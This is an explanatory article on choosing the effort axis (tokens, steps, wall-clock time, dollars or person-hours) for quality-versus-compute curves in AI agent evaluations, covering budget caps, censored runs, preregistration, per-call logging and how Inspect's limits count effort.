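# Choosing the effort axis for quality-versus-compute curves in AI evaluations

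## What an effort axis is and why evaluations need one

The effort axis is the horizontal axis of a graph that plots an AI system's score on a test against the effort spent. Effort can be measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), steps, hours, dollars, or the working time of human testers. Such graphs matter most for AI agents, which work through a task in many actions and can often do more if the evaluator lets them run longer.

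### Tasks, runs, steps and tokens

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software developers, describes an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to its output. A task is a single test item with its own success criteria. In the simplest evaluations, the system answers a question once and a grader marks the answer. Agent evaluations take longer. The agent might receive a faulty program, read some files, edit one, run the tests, read the error messages and try again before the grader checks the outcome. For an agent that books flights, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent wrote in its last message.

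A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent also needs software, called a scaffold, that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. The US standards institute NIST (2026) defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model together with scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. As Anthropic points out, an agent's score therefore measures the model and the scaffold working together.

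A run is one independent attempt by an agent at one task. The same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators usually make several runs per task. Within a run, a step is one cycle in which the scaffold calls the model and carries out the action the model chooses. Many evaluators say "turn" instead. *Setting Limits*, a page in the manual for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes turns from messages because one call to the model often results in several messages, one from the model and the others from the tools it used.

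At each step, the scaffold normally sends the model the conversation so far, so much of the input late in a run is text the model has already processed. Providers charge less for this repeated text, called cached input. A run's total tokens are its new input, cached input and output, which includes the model's reasoning. If the conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffold may replace the earlier parts with a summary so that the run can continue, a step called context compaction.

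### Why a score needs its budget

An agent that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have run out of budget. A score alone does not show which, or how much a larger budget would raise it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave recent models far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average (±11.0, on only twelve problems). On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

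Many published results leave out the budget. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources (papers, developers' reports and leaderboards) for five benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit, 57 gave no turn limit and 57 gave no cost limit. Some evaluators may not have set these limits, but readers still cannot tell how much effort was used to get the score.

### The capability curve

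The remedy is to report the score at every level of effort up to the largest one tried. The result is a capability curve, also known as a quality-versus-compute curve. In the definition that McFadyen and colleagues use, each run $i$ has a final score $s_i$, which is 1 or 0 on a pass-or-fail task, and a token count $\kappa_i$ at which the run first earned that score. The run counts as zero until then and as $s_i$ from then on:

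$$S_i(t) = s_i \ \text{if } \kappa_i \le t, \quad \text{otherwise } 0.$$

The curve is the mean over all $N$ runs:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(t).$$

Five invented runs show how this works. The evaluator lets each run use at most 10 million tokens.

| Run | How it ended | Tokens used by then |
|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 0.4 million |
| B | Success | 2 million |
| C | Success | 9 million |
| D | The agent stopped with a wrong answer | 3 million |
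| E | Still at work when the budget ran out | 10 million |

The curve stays at zero until run A succeeds at 0.4 million tokens, which raises it to 20%. It reaches 40% at 2 million and 60% at 9 million. An evaluator who had allowed only 1 million tokens would have published a score of 20% instead of the 60% reached with 10 million, for the same agent on the same task.

A curve built this way can never fall, because once a run succeeds, it counts as a success from then on. If the agent may submit several answers, one correct answer is enough, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer instead, solve rates dropped on most of their benchmarks.

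Under the definition above, a run that earns partial credit of 0.3 at 1 million tokens and 0.7 at 4 million counts as zero until it reaches 4 million. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the best score so far, which would give that run 0.3 between 1 million and 4 million tokens. The two definitions give the same curve on pass-or-fail tasks.

### Budget caps and censored runs

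The 10 million tokens in the example are a budget cap, the limit at which the evaluator stops an unfinished run. Evaluators need caps because an agent can get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, and every further step costs money. Inspect can apply a cap in clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens or dollars. When a run hits a cap, the software scores whatever the agent has done by then rather than producing an error, and AISI notes that the verdict is nearly always "incorrect".

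Two caps can apply to one run. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) caps each run at 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens, and the run ends when it reaches either cap. In the weighted count, an output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and a cached input token counts a tenth as much as a new one.

Runs D and E both failed, but for different reasons. In run D the agent chose to stop, so a larger budget would not have changed the result unless the scaffold had pushed the agent to continue. Run E is censored, meaning that the cap stopped it before the agent succeeded or gave up. The evaluator knows only that success, if it was possible at all, would have taken more than 10 million tokens. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats such runs in the same way, defining an agent's time-to-success as the number of interactions it needs to complete a task and recording a censored outcome when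 the budget runs out first. With a cap of 20 million tokens, the curve for these five runs might have ended at 60% or at 80%.

The amount of censoring in an evaluation depends on the agent as well as the cap. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can deploy research artifacts, separates runs that the agent ended itself from runs that hit a time or step limit. GPT-5.3-Codex failed 25 runs, 13 of them at a limit. GPT-5.4-Mini failed 47, only five of them at a limit, and ended the other 42 itself. Higher limits might therefore have helped GPT-5.3-Codex a good deal but could have done little for GPT-5.4-Mini. Seven of the 16 GPT-5.3-Codex runs that timed out still passed the final check, so a run that hits a cap has not necessarily failed.

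Whether a run counts as giving up or being cut off depends partly on the evaluator's stopping rules. McFadyen and colleagues had a second model watch for repetition and end any run in which the agent submitted the same answer three times in a row. When agents were told whether each answer was right on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 65.8% of runs ended in success, 21.0% in repetition and 13.2% at the cap of 10 million tokens. Strictly, only the runs that reached the cap are censored. A looser repetition rule would have let some of the runs stopped for repetition continue to success or to the cap.

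AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that a curve still rising at the cap gives a lower bound on what the agent can do. Tasks that take a skilled human longest tend to need the most tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. In AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, agents solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On a much longer exercise, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million. The budget also affects how fast successive models appear to improve.

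A flat curve is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on turns or time can flatten a curve plotted against tokens, because the limit stops the runs and the token axis does not show it.

### Why the axis is usually logarithmic

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the stretch from 100,000 to 1 million tokens is as wide as the stretch from 1 million to 10 million. This is useful because token budgets vary so widely. AISI reports, from work it has yet to publish in full, that agents need thousands of tokens for tasks that take a human one minute, millions for tasks that take an hour, and billions for tasks that take a week. No linear axis can show all three legibly. Even in the five-run example, a linear axis from zero to 10 million tokens puts the first success 4% of the way along, where it is hard to see, while a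 logarithmic axis starting at 100,000 puts it at 30%.

There is a theoretical reason too. The simplest way to spend more effort is to start afresh many times and keep the best result. Liu and colleagues prove that the gain from doing so is constant for each tenfold increase in tokens, if quality is expressed on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The argument is short. Take $n$ attempts in one batch and $m$ in another, all independent, of equal token cost and with no tied scores. Each of the $n + m$ attempts is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the first batch beats the second with odds of $n$ to $m$. On the Elo scale, odds of $n$ to $m$ are a lead of

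$$400 \log_{10}(n/m).$$

Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds 400 points, regardless of the starting number. This relationship is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and an evaluator can compare an agent's own curve with that line to see whether a long run uses tokens better than restarts would.

A third advantage is that multiplying every effort count by the same factor moves the curve sideways without changing its shape. Liu and colleagues rely on this when they include cached input in their counts. They argue that over a long run, the totals with and without cached input grow roughly in proportion, because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at each step. Early in a run, while the conversation is still growing, the proportion can change.

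The drawback of a logarithmic axis is that it visually understates the compute used in the last stretch. In the five-run example, the curve rises by 20 points up to 1 million tokens and by 40 points between 1 million and 10 million, which looks like acceleration. However, the second stretch gained far fewer points per token than the first.

### Five units for the same runs

The unit so far has been tokens, but the definitions of the curve, the cap and the censored run work for any count that only goes up during a run. Evaluators use five such counts.

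- A token axis counts the text that the model has processed up to a given point in the run. Some evaluators count total tokens, while others count output alone or give each kind of token its own weight.
- A step axis counts calls to the model from the start of the run. A one-line command and a long stretch of reasoning followed by a command are one step each.
- Wall-clock time is the time that passes from the start of a run, waits included. Inspect can also count working time, which leaves out waits such as those for a free connection to the model.
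- A dollar axis shows what the run has cost so far at a stated price list. Inspect works this out from four prices for each model: for input, for output, and for writing to and reading from the cache.
- A person-hour is one hour of work by one human red-teamer, a tester who tries to make a system fail or misbehave. The curve then shows how much the testers have achieved by the time they have put in a given number of hours.

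If the records are good enough, an evaluator can plot the same runs on several of these axes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for security agents by applying lower budgets to completed runs and plotting scores against dollars, tokens and tool calls. Liu and colleagues use tokens to compare agents, but switch to wall-clock time to compare agents with human programmers, who have no token count. When results from one programming contest are plotted against time, the agents' curves flatten within their runs of up to 72 hours, while the ten best humans keep improving for days and overtake them.

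Changing the unit of effort changes the shape of the curve, because the ratio between units changes during a run. In *Proof of Time* (2026), raising the message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often made token use grow faster than the limit. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, a cap of 50 turns corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and a cap of 250 turns to about 16 million, so five times the turns takes about 34 times the tokens. If an agent gains 10 percentage points between those caps, the gain per tenfold increase in effort is about 14 points measured in turns and about 6.5 measured in tokens. An evaluator who stops once the gain falls below 10 points per tenfold increase would therefore continue if using turns and stop if using tokens.

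Rankings can change in the same way. Suppose a second agent has the same successes and failures as in the five runs above, but uses twice as many tokens in each run, at a third of the price per token. It ranks below the first agent on a token axis at every budget where the curves differ, but above it on a dollar axis, because each success costs two thirds as much.

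## Start from the decision the curve must inform

Which of the five units to use depends on what somebody will decide after reading the curve, so it cannot be determined from the runs alone. A government that wants to know what a hostile state could do with a model needs a different axis from a developer who wants to know whether a filter would hold up against a determined user.

The table below lists a primary and a secondary unit for each of six common decisions. The evaluator reports both, so that readers with a different decision to make can still use the results.

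| Decision | Primary unit | Secondary unit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could a well-resourced actor achieve? | Total tokens | Dollars | The runs stop while the curve is still rising, and readers take the last score for a ceiling |
| What could an actor with a given sum achieve? | Dollars | Total tokens | Prices fall and the answer goes out of date |
| How fast do models improve between generations? | Total tokens, at matched budgets | Constant-price cost | A small budget hides the gains of the newest models |
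| Does a safeguard withstand skilled people? | Person-hours | Dollars | The testers are less skilled than real attackers |
| Could an attacker do harm inside a fixed time window? | Wall-clock time | Total tokens | Speed depends on hardware, load and the number of parallel runs |
| Does a halted evaluation already say enough? | The unit of the cap that stopped the runs | Dollars | The cap itself flattened the curve |

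### Which unit suits which decision

McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of a capability curve matter. The high-compute end indicates what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low-compute end indicates how accessible a capability is, including to people with few resources who would misuse it.

A well-resourced actor such as a state is unlikely to run out of money before the agent stops making progress, so the evaluator needs to know whether more effort still raises the score. Total tokens measure that effort without depending on prices. The token budgets have to be large. On its suite of short cyber tasks, AISI found that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens. It also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, where a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier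 models could not.

For an actor with a limited budget, effort should be measured in dollars. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, describes attackers who target many systems, can retry freely and need to succeed only occasionally. Their main barrier is cost, and Irregular thinks they could afford operations costing $100 or even $1,000. It therefore recommends basing the cutoff on the relevant attackers' resources and reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs.

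A token budget is a poor substitute here because prices differ so much. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists two older models priced at $15 and $0.10 per million input tokens, so $1,000 buys about 67 million input tokens from one and 10 billion from the other. Prices also change. If they fall tenfold, an actor who could afford only 10 million tokens can afford 100 million, and can reach scores that only richer actors could reach before.

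Irregular suggests that if a failed attempt would alert the target, the chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost. Of the five units, steps come closest to measuring the risk of detection, since each action gives the defender another chance to notice.

To track progress between generations, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models under the same protocol, at matched budgets and over a wide shared range. Tokens suit this purpose because price cuts do not change token counts. The size of the budget also affects the measured rate of progress. AISI estimated models' time horizons on its cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes with 80% success. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the slope is in doublings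 per year, a horizon that doubles every eight months at the smaller budget doubles every five at the larger one. The larger budget raised one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

Falling prices matter when the question is how fast the danger is growing. Irregular notes that if a model became 100 times cheaper and changed in no other way, a $100,000 attack would cost $1,000. Constant-price cost, which applies one fixed price list to every recorded run, would leave this change out. An evaluator who reports constant-price cost should therefore say whether the subject is the models or the people who can afford them.

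Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with something harmful, such as a filter on its answers. When skilled people try to get around one, the scarce resource is their working time, so the evaluator should count person-hours. Token counts would be a poor measure of their effort, because a tester may think for an hour and then type two sentences.

Wall-clock time is the right axis when the decision depends on a fixed time window. If a bank replaces its access keys every 24 hours, an attack that needs the same keys for 30 hours fails however little it costs. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the hardware and serving software, since speeds can vary dramatically between platforms. Wall-clock time also doesn't reflect the extra compute used by parallel work. Ten copies of an agent running side by side take no longer than one, but use about ten times as many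 tokens.

The last decision in the table concerns an evaluation that has already stopped, perhaps because the money ran out. A cumulative curve cannot fall, so once the score has passed a danger threshold, continuing the same runs cannot bring it back below. The evaluator can stop there, provided there were enough runs to rule out luck. A score below the threshold is harder to interpret, because the evaluator also needs evidence that the curve would have levelled off before reaching it. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" for this purpose by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute.

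The primary unit here is the one whose limit stopped the runs, since a turn limit can make a curve plotted against tokens flatten. Dollars are a useful second unit even if no run succeeded. Irregular asks evaluators to state what they spent on an unsolved task, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2.

### Five tests of a unit

A good unit for the effort axis would pass five tests:

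1. The evaluator can read it during the run, so that the record shows how much effort each success took.
2. The evaluator can cap it, stopping a run at a limit set in that unit.
3. It means the same across systems, so that equal counts represent equal effort.
4. It stays stable over time, so that the same run repeated next year would give about the same count.
5. It lies close to the decision, because the limit in the real world comes in that unit.

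| Unit | Readable during the run | Can be capped | Same across systems | Stable over time | Close to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | For questions about the model itself |
| Steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Only where each action carries a risk |
| Wall-clock time | Yes | Yes | No | No | For time windows |
| Dollars | Yes, with a price list | Yes | Mostly | No | For actors with limited money |
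| Person-hours | If testers log their time | Yes | No | No | For safeguards against people |

No unit passes all five tests. Tokens do well on the practical ones, but models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model usually takes more computation than a token from a small one. Some tokens may also be hidden from researchers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of reasoning efficiency, uses visible output as its main measure because researchers can observe it for both open and closed models.

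Steps are less comparable. If one scaffold lets an agent send five commands at once and another allows only one at a time, the same five commands count as one step in the first and five in the second. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) raised a similar objection to counting training steps, because some training methods can increase the count arbitrarily.

Wall-clock time changes with the provider's hardware and load. Dollars are easier to compare because a buyer can spend them on any agent, but prices change and vary between buyers. Irregular notes that an attacker who has invested in tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluator did, while an unskilled attacker who cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup may pay more. An experienced red-teamer gets more done in an hour than a beginner, and testers improve with practice.

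The most stable measures of effort are rarely the ones closest to the decision. Tokens and steps count what the software did, which stays the same in the record. Most decisions depend on how much somebody has to pay, wait or work. Dollars, clock time and person-hours measure this, but they change with markets, machines and people. Constant-price cost makes dollars stable, but it no longer shows what an attacker would pay today.

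### Fixing the axis before the results

Evaluators who choose the axis after seeing the results can pick one that favours the conclusion they want. A developer may want its model to rank first, or the curve to look flat so that testing can end. Dehghani and colleagues found that rankings of model designs reversed between measures of efficiency such as parameter count and speed. They warned that researchers can misrepresent a model's efficiency, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only favourable measures.

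A small calculation shows how much freedom this gives. Suppose four agents are equally good, so that chance alone decides which comes first on any axis. A developer whose agent is among them has a 25% chance of winning on an axis chosen in advance. With five unrelated axes to choose from, the chance of winning on at least one is

$$1 - (3/4)^5 \approx 76\%.$$

The true figure is lower because real axes are related and person-hours seldom apply to the same runs as the other units. But even two unrelated axes would raise the chance to 44%.

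Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, studied the same problem in behavioural experiments on AI models. Her simulation measured anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. A researcher could find strong human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on which combinations they reported. Vaccaro attributes the danger to how many defensible choices there are and how easy each one is to try. Changing the effort axis is even easier, since it requires no new runs.

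Her remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. Her template covers the exact model versions, limits on tokens, time and retries, the primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. Researchers also disclose their pilot tests. For a capability curve, the plan should state:

- the decision that the curve must inform, and why the primary unit suits it
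- the exact definition of that unit, including which tokens, price list or clock the evaluator will use
- the cap, and the rule for stopping or for comparing agents
- the secondary units, and any axes on which the evaluator has already plotted pilot runs.

The evaluator can still publish other axes, as long as readers can see which one was chosen first. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) includes a checklist for preregistered evaluations. The checklist rules out substituting another metric or moving a threshold afterwards, and evaluators write "unmeasured" for any item they cannot fill in. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, includes a check for a public plan that predates the evaluation.

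A plan offers less protection if the models are already available, because the evaluator may have tried them first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes running the decisive test on the first eligible model released after registration. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah took settings that had produced a false result on one model and repeated them on the next. The false result did not recur in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered trial on a new model, it did not recur for six of seven settings.

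This would probably work less well for effort axes. A prompt tuned to one model often fails on the next, but a provider with low prices may well price its next model low too, and a dollar axis would favour both models. Registering the unit does not remove that advantage, so the plan should also justify the unit by the decision the curve must inform.

### The case for one standard unit

If every evaluation used total tokens, evaluators couldn't pick the axis that favored their results, and readers could compare results from different evaluators directly, which they often can't do now. McFadyen and colleagues had to convert published limits to a common scale by measuring how many tokens their own runs had used by the time each limit would have applied. On TerminalBench, limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours became roughly 1 million to 7.3 million tokens, so a twentyfold range in time corresponded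 to a less than eightfold range in estimated tokens.

Token counts also arguably reflect cost. *OS-SPEAR* (2026), a toolkit for testing agents that operate computers, argues that token use directly affects what users pay, which latency and step counts don't capture. Readers can convert a token record into dollars using any price list, but they can't recover token counts from a dollar total unless they know the mix of input and output tokens.

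There is some evidence that the exact way of counting tokens matters little. *Beyond Accuracy* ranked 14 models by efficiency on three sets of reasoning problems, using output tokens and then total tokens. The rank correlations were between 0.987 and 1.000, where 1 means an identical order. The result may not hold for long agent runs, which re-read far more cached input. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), the coding agent Codex used more new input and output than Claude Code at every effort level but cost less, because most of Claude Code's cost came from reading cached text.

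The argument against a standard is that decisions differ, and tokens do not track the other units closely enough to replace them. When *Beyond Accuracy* replaced tokens with elapsed time, the rank correlation fell to 0.270 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), but was still 0.899 on a set of logic problems. With estimated processor hours on another benchmark, it was 0.325. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents on the research benchmark CORE-Bench, also found that accuracy related differently to total tokens than to cost.

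A token standard would also need agreed weights for input and output tokens. *OS-SPEAR* counts an output token as three input tokens, while *Agent in a Bottle* counts it as two. Such weights are a simplified price list, so they bring back some of the price dependence that tokens were supposed to avoid.

Regulation has not settled on a single unit either. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it recognise in its safety chapter (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) that risk assessment should include the computing resources available when a model runs. They may use time, inference compute or several other measures to define when they carry out lighter evaluations.

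The case for reporting token counts with every curve is stronger than the case for making them the standard axis. An evaluator can plot dollars for a decision about money, or hours for a decision about time, and publish the token counts alongside. Readers can then recalculate the cost when prices change, if the evaluator reports new input, cached input and output tokens separately.

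## Record each run so that it can be plotted in any unit

The evaluator should log every call to the model so that readers can convert a capability curve from one unit to another. The curve depends on how much effort the agent had used when it succeeded, and a total for each run gives only the effort used by the end.

An evaluator who logged no tokens and later gave each run the average for its problem would plot many runs in the wrong place, because token use varies widely between runs on the same problem. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran each of eight models four times on 500 software engineering problems. On the same problem, a model's most expensive run cost about twice as much as its cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

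### What to log

| At every model call | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Step number, and whether the agent or a helper made the call | The step axis |
| New input tokens | Tokens and dollars |
| Cached input tokens, with reads and writes separate | Tokens and dollars |
| Output tokens, and how many of them were reasoning | Tokens and dollars |
| Start and end time of the model call and of each tool call | Wall-clock time |
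| Waiting time and number of retries | Separating the agent's work from delays |
| Charges for tools, such as a paid search service | Dollars |
| The model requested, the model that answered, and its reasoning setting | Prices and comparisons |
| The score so far, if the evaluator graded the work at this step | The effort at which success came |

For the run as a whole, the evaluator also needs to record the dated price list, every cap in force, which cap, if any, stopped the run, and the versions of the scaffold and the evaluation software.

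Inspect stores most of this. For each model call, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the start and completion times, the number of retries and the working time of the attempt that succeeded. For each run, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists total time, working time, number of turns, token usage for each model and the limit that halted the run. The log also records the exact version of the evaluation's code and whether anyone had changed the code since that version was saved.

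The output count already includes reasoning tokens, so adding them again would count them twice. The reasoning setting matters because it can multiply the cost of a run. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 on five software engineering tasks at three reasoning settings, and the highest setting cost 3.6 to 6.5 times as much as the lowest, depending on the task.

The model that answers may not be the one the evaluator requested. A provider's safety filter can refuse a request and pass it to a fallback model, and some services route requests between models. If the service reports which model answered, Inspect uses that model's price to calculate the cost. If it has no price for that model, it uses the requested model's price and issues a warning, so the dollar figure may be wrong.

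Tool charges need a separate entry because Inspect computes cost from tokens alone. Start and end times are more useful than durations because an agent can run several tools at once. If two 10-second tool calls start together, the run takes 10 seconds longer, but their durations add up to 20.

Grading only the finished run doesn't show how much effort the agent had used when it first succeeded. Suppose an agent has a correct solution at step 40 and spends 60 more steps checking it. Grading at the end would put the success at step 100. The evaluator can instead grade a copy of the work every few steps, and Inspect can store the intermediate scores. Grading every ten steps locates the success to within ten steps. The agent should not see the scores unless feedback is part of the test, and the run's totals should exclude the grader's tokens and time. If grading during the run is impractical,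 the evaluator should label the axis as effort at submission.

### What Inspect's limits count

Inspect's six limits differ in what they count and in when they can stop a run.

| Limit | What Inspect counts | When it can stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Clock time since the start | As soon as the program can be interrupted |
| Working time | Clock time minus the waits that Inspect recognises | At periodic checks, such as at a model call |
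| Messages | All messages now in the conversation | Before a model call, or when the conversation exceeds the limit |
| Turns | Completed model calls, however many retries each one took | After each call |
| Tokens | All tokens, output tokens only, or a weighted mix | At a model call |
| Cost | Token counts multiplied by the evaluator's price list | At a model call |

Working time is the hardest of these to interpret. Inspect subtracts from clock time any waits for a connection, failed requests and the pauses before retrying them, and waits for a person to approve an action. If a background program keeps working during such a wait, Inspect does not count that work. AISI warns that a run can therefore last much longer than its working limit, and advises also setting a clock limit, for example 30 minutes alongside a working limit of 10. Working time can also be too high, because some providers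 do not report how long a successful request took, in which case it may include retries.

The message limit applies to the number of messages currently in the conversation. Context compaction can presumably make this count fall, which rules it out as an effort axis. The turn count only rises, but it leaves out the calls that Inspect makes to summarise a long conversation. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model* explains that Inspect counts those calls towards the token and cost limits. A run with many summaries can therefore reach its token limit after fewer turns than the evaluator expected.

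Some model calls appear in the usage figures but don't count towards the caps. Inspect suspends its cost, token, turn and working-time limits while a second model running within Inspect monitors the agent or approves its actions, so a run's reported cost can exceed its cost cap. To plot the agent's effort alone, the evaluator has to subtract the monitor's share, which is possible only if the log records the source of each call. Inspect labels many of these calls automatically and lets developers label others, such as those made by a model playing the user.

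Inspect checks token, turn and cost limits only when the code calling the model triggers the check, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* calls "cooperative" checking. A long call can therefore take a run past its cap, so the evaluator should plot the usage that Inspect recorded rather than the planned cap.

The cap can change too. Inspect lets an operator alter limits while an evaluation is running and logs who made each change and when. New versions of the software can also change what a limit does, so the same settings can produce different runs before and after an update. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a correction, released on 31 October, for certain agents that run inside the test environment. Reaching a limit set for such an agent previously ended the whole run, but now ends only that agent.

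Recording why each run stopped can help keep a comparison fair. Smékal compared detailed task descriptions with sparse ones, at first capping every run at 60 turns. Agents with sparse descriptions needed more turns, so the cap cut them off more often. He repeated the 112 affected runs with a cap of 120 turns, and 108 succeeded. If he had recorded only that these runs failed, the sparse descriptions would have looked less effective than they were.

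### Why total tokens grow with the square of the steps

In the agents that Bai and colleagues studied, the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation at every step, unchanged. Suppose the conversation starts with $s$ tokens of instructions and each step adds $m$ tokens, made up of the model's output and the results from its tools. At step 1 the model reads $s$ tokens. At step 2 it reads $s + m$, at step 3 it reads $s + 2m$, and at step $j$ it reads $s + (j-1)m$. Over $k$ steps, the input adds up to

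$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[s + (j-1)m\right] = ks + \frac{mk(k-1)}{2}.$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because each step adds text that the agent has to read again at every later step. The second term becomes larger once $k$ exceeds $1 + 2s/m$. If an agent starts with 4,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step, this happens after five steps.

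If each step adds about the same amount of text, total input tokens grow quadratically with the number of steps, so doubling the steps in a long run roughly quadruples the input. Bai and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which would be much faster.

The formula doesn't apply when the scaffold uses context compaction. Suppose a summary after step 50 brings the conversation back to its original length. The next 50 steps then use as many tokens as the first 50, so the total doubles instead of nearly quadrupling. If the scaffold summarises regularly, the total grows roughly linearly with the number of steps.

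### One run in every unit

The following run uses invented but plausible figures. The agent starts with 4,000 tokens and takes 100 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which 500 are output and 1,500 are tool results. By the formula, the input comes to

$$100 \times 4{,}000 + \frac{2{,}000 \times 100 \times 99}{2} = 10.3 \text{ million tokens}.$$

The output adds 50,000, for a total of 10.35 million.

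The price depends on how much of the input is new. The model reads 4,000 new tokens at step 1 and 2,000 at each of the other 99 steps, because its previous output comes back as input along with the tool results. That makes 202,000 new input tokens. The other 10,098,000 come from the cache. Suppose a million tokens cost $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. The run then costs $1.01 for new input, $5.05 for cached input and $1.25 for output, or $7.31 in all.

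If the model writes 50 tokens a second, it spends 10 seconds writing in each step. The tools take another 10 seconds per step, so the run lasts 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, ignoring waits and the time the model takes to read its input. No human tester takes part, so there are no person-hours to count.

| Steps | Time | Total tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 s (25%) | 0.71 million (7%) | $0.90 (12%) |
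| 50 | 1,000 s (50%) | 2.68 million (26%) | $2.41 (33%) |
| 75 | 1,500 s (75%) | 5.89 million (57%) | $4.55 (62%) |
| 100 | 2,000 s (100%) | 10.35 million (100%) | $7.31 (100%) |

Halfway through its steps, the agent has used half the time, 26% of the tokens and 33% of the money. The share of money falls between the shares of steps and tokens because the cost of output and new input grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the cost of cached input grows with its square. A success at step 50 would therefore appear at different points on the time, token and dollar axes.

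The size of a grading error also depends on the unit. If the agent had its solution at step 40 but the evaluator graded only at the end, the step axis would overstate the effort by a factor of 2.5. The token axis would overstate it by a factor of six, because the agent had used only 1.74 million tokens by step 40.

A cap of 10 million tokens would stop this run at 10.15 million. After step 98 the count is 9.95 million, which is still under the cap, so the agent may take another step.

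Without caching, all 10.3 million input tokens would be billed at full price and the run would cost $52.75, about seven times as much. The step and token counts would be the same, so neither would show the difference. A log of every call also shows when the cache fails only once, which can still add noticeably to the bill late in a run. At step 100 the model re-reads 200,000 tokens, and paying full price for them would add $0.90, or 12% of the cost of the entire run.

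Providers may also charge extra to store text in the cache. In AISI's example price file, writing to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input for both models listed. If that applied to all the new input here, the run would cost $7.56. A search service that charged one cent per step would add another dollar.

### Where the tokens and the money go

For comparison, Smékal reports that across his 2,700 runs of Kimi K3, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, and new input made up 13.4% of the cost. The cache hit rate was 96.3%. If that is the share of input tokens that came from the cache, the other figures in the table follow by arithmetic.

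| Kind of token | Invented run: tokens | Invented run: cost | Kimi K3: tokens | Kimi K3: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2.0% | 13.8% | 3.6% | 13.4% |
| Cached input | 97.6% | 69.1% | 93.7% | 35.5% |
| Output | 0.5% | 17.1% | 2.7% | 51.1% |

In both cases, cached input makes up nearly all the tokens, so an axis of total tokens mostly measures how much text the model re-reads. The shares of cost are very different, even though the price ratios are the same. As in the invented run, the Kimi K3 shares imply that an output token cost about five times as much as a new input token, and a new input token about ten times as much as a cached one.

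Part of the difference comes from run length. Smékal's tasks took a median of 12 to 38 turns, and shorter runs re-read less. If the invented run had stopped at step 30, output would have made up 33% of its cost instead of 17%. The rest of the difference comes from Kimi K3 producing more output relative to its input.

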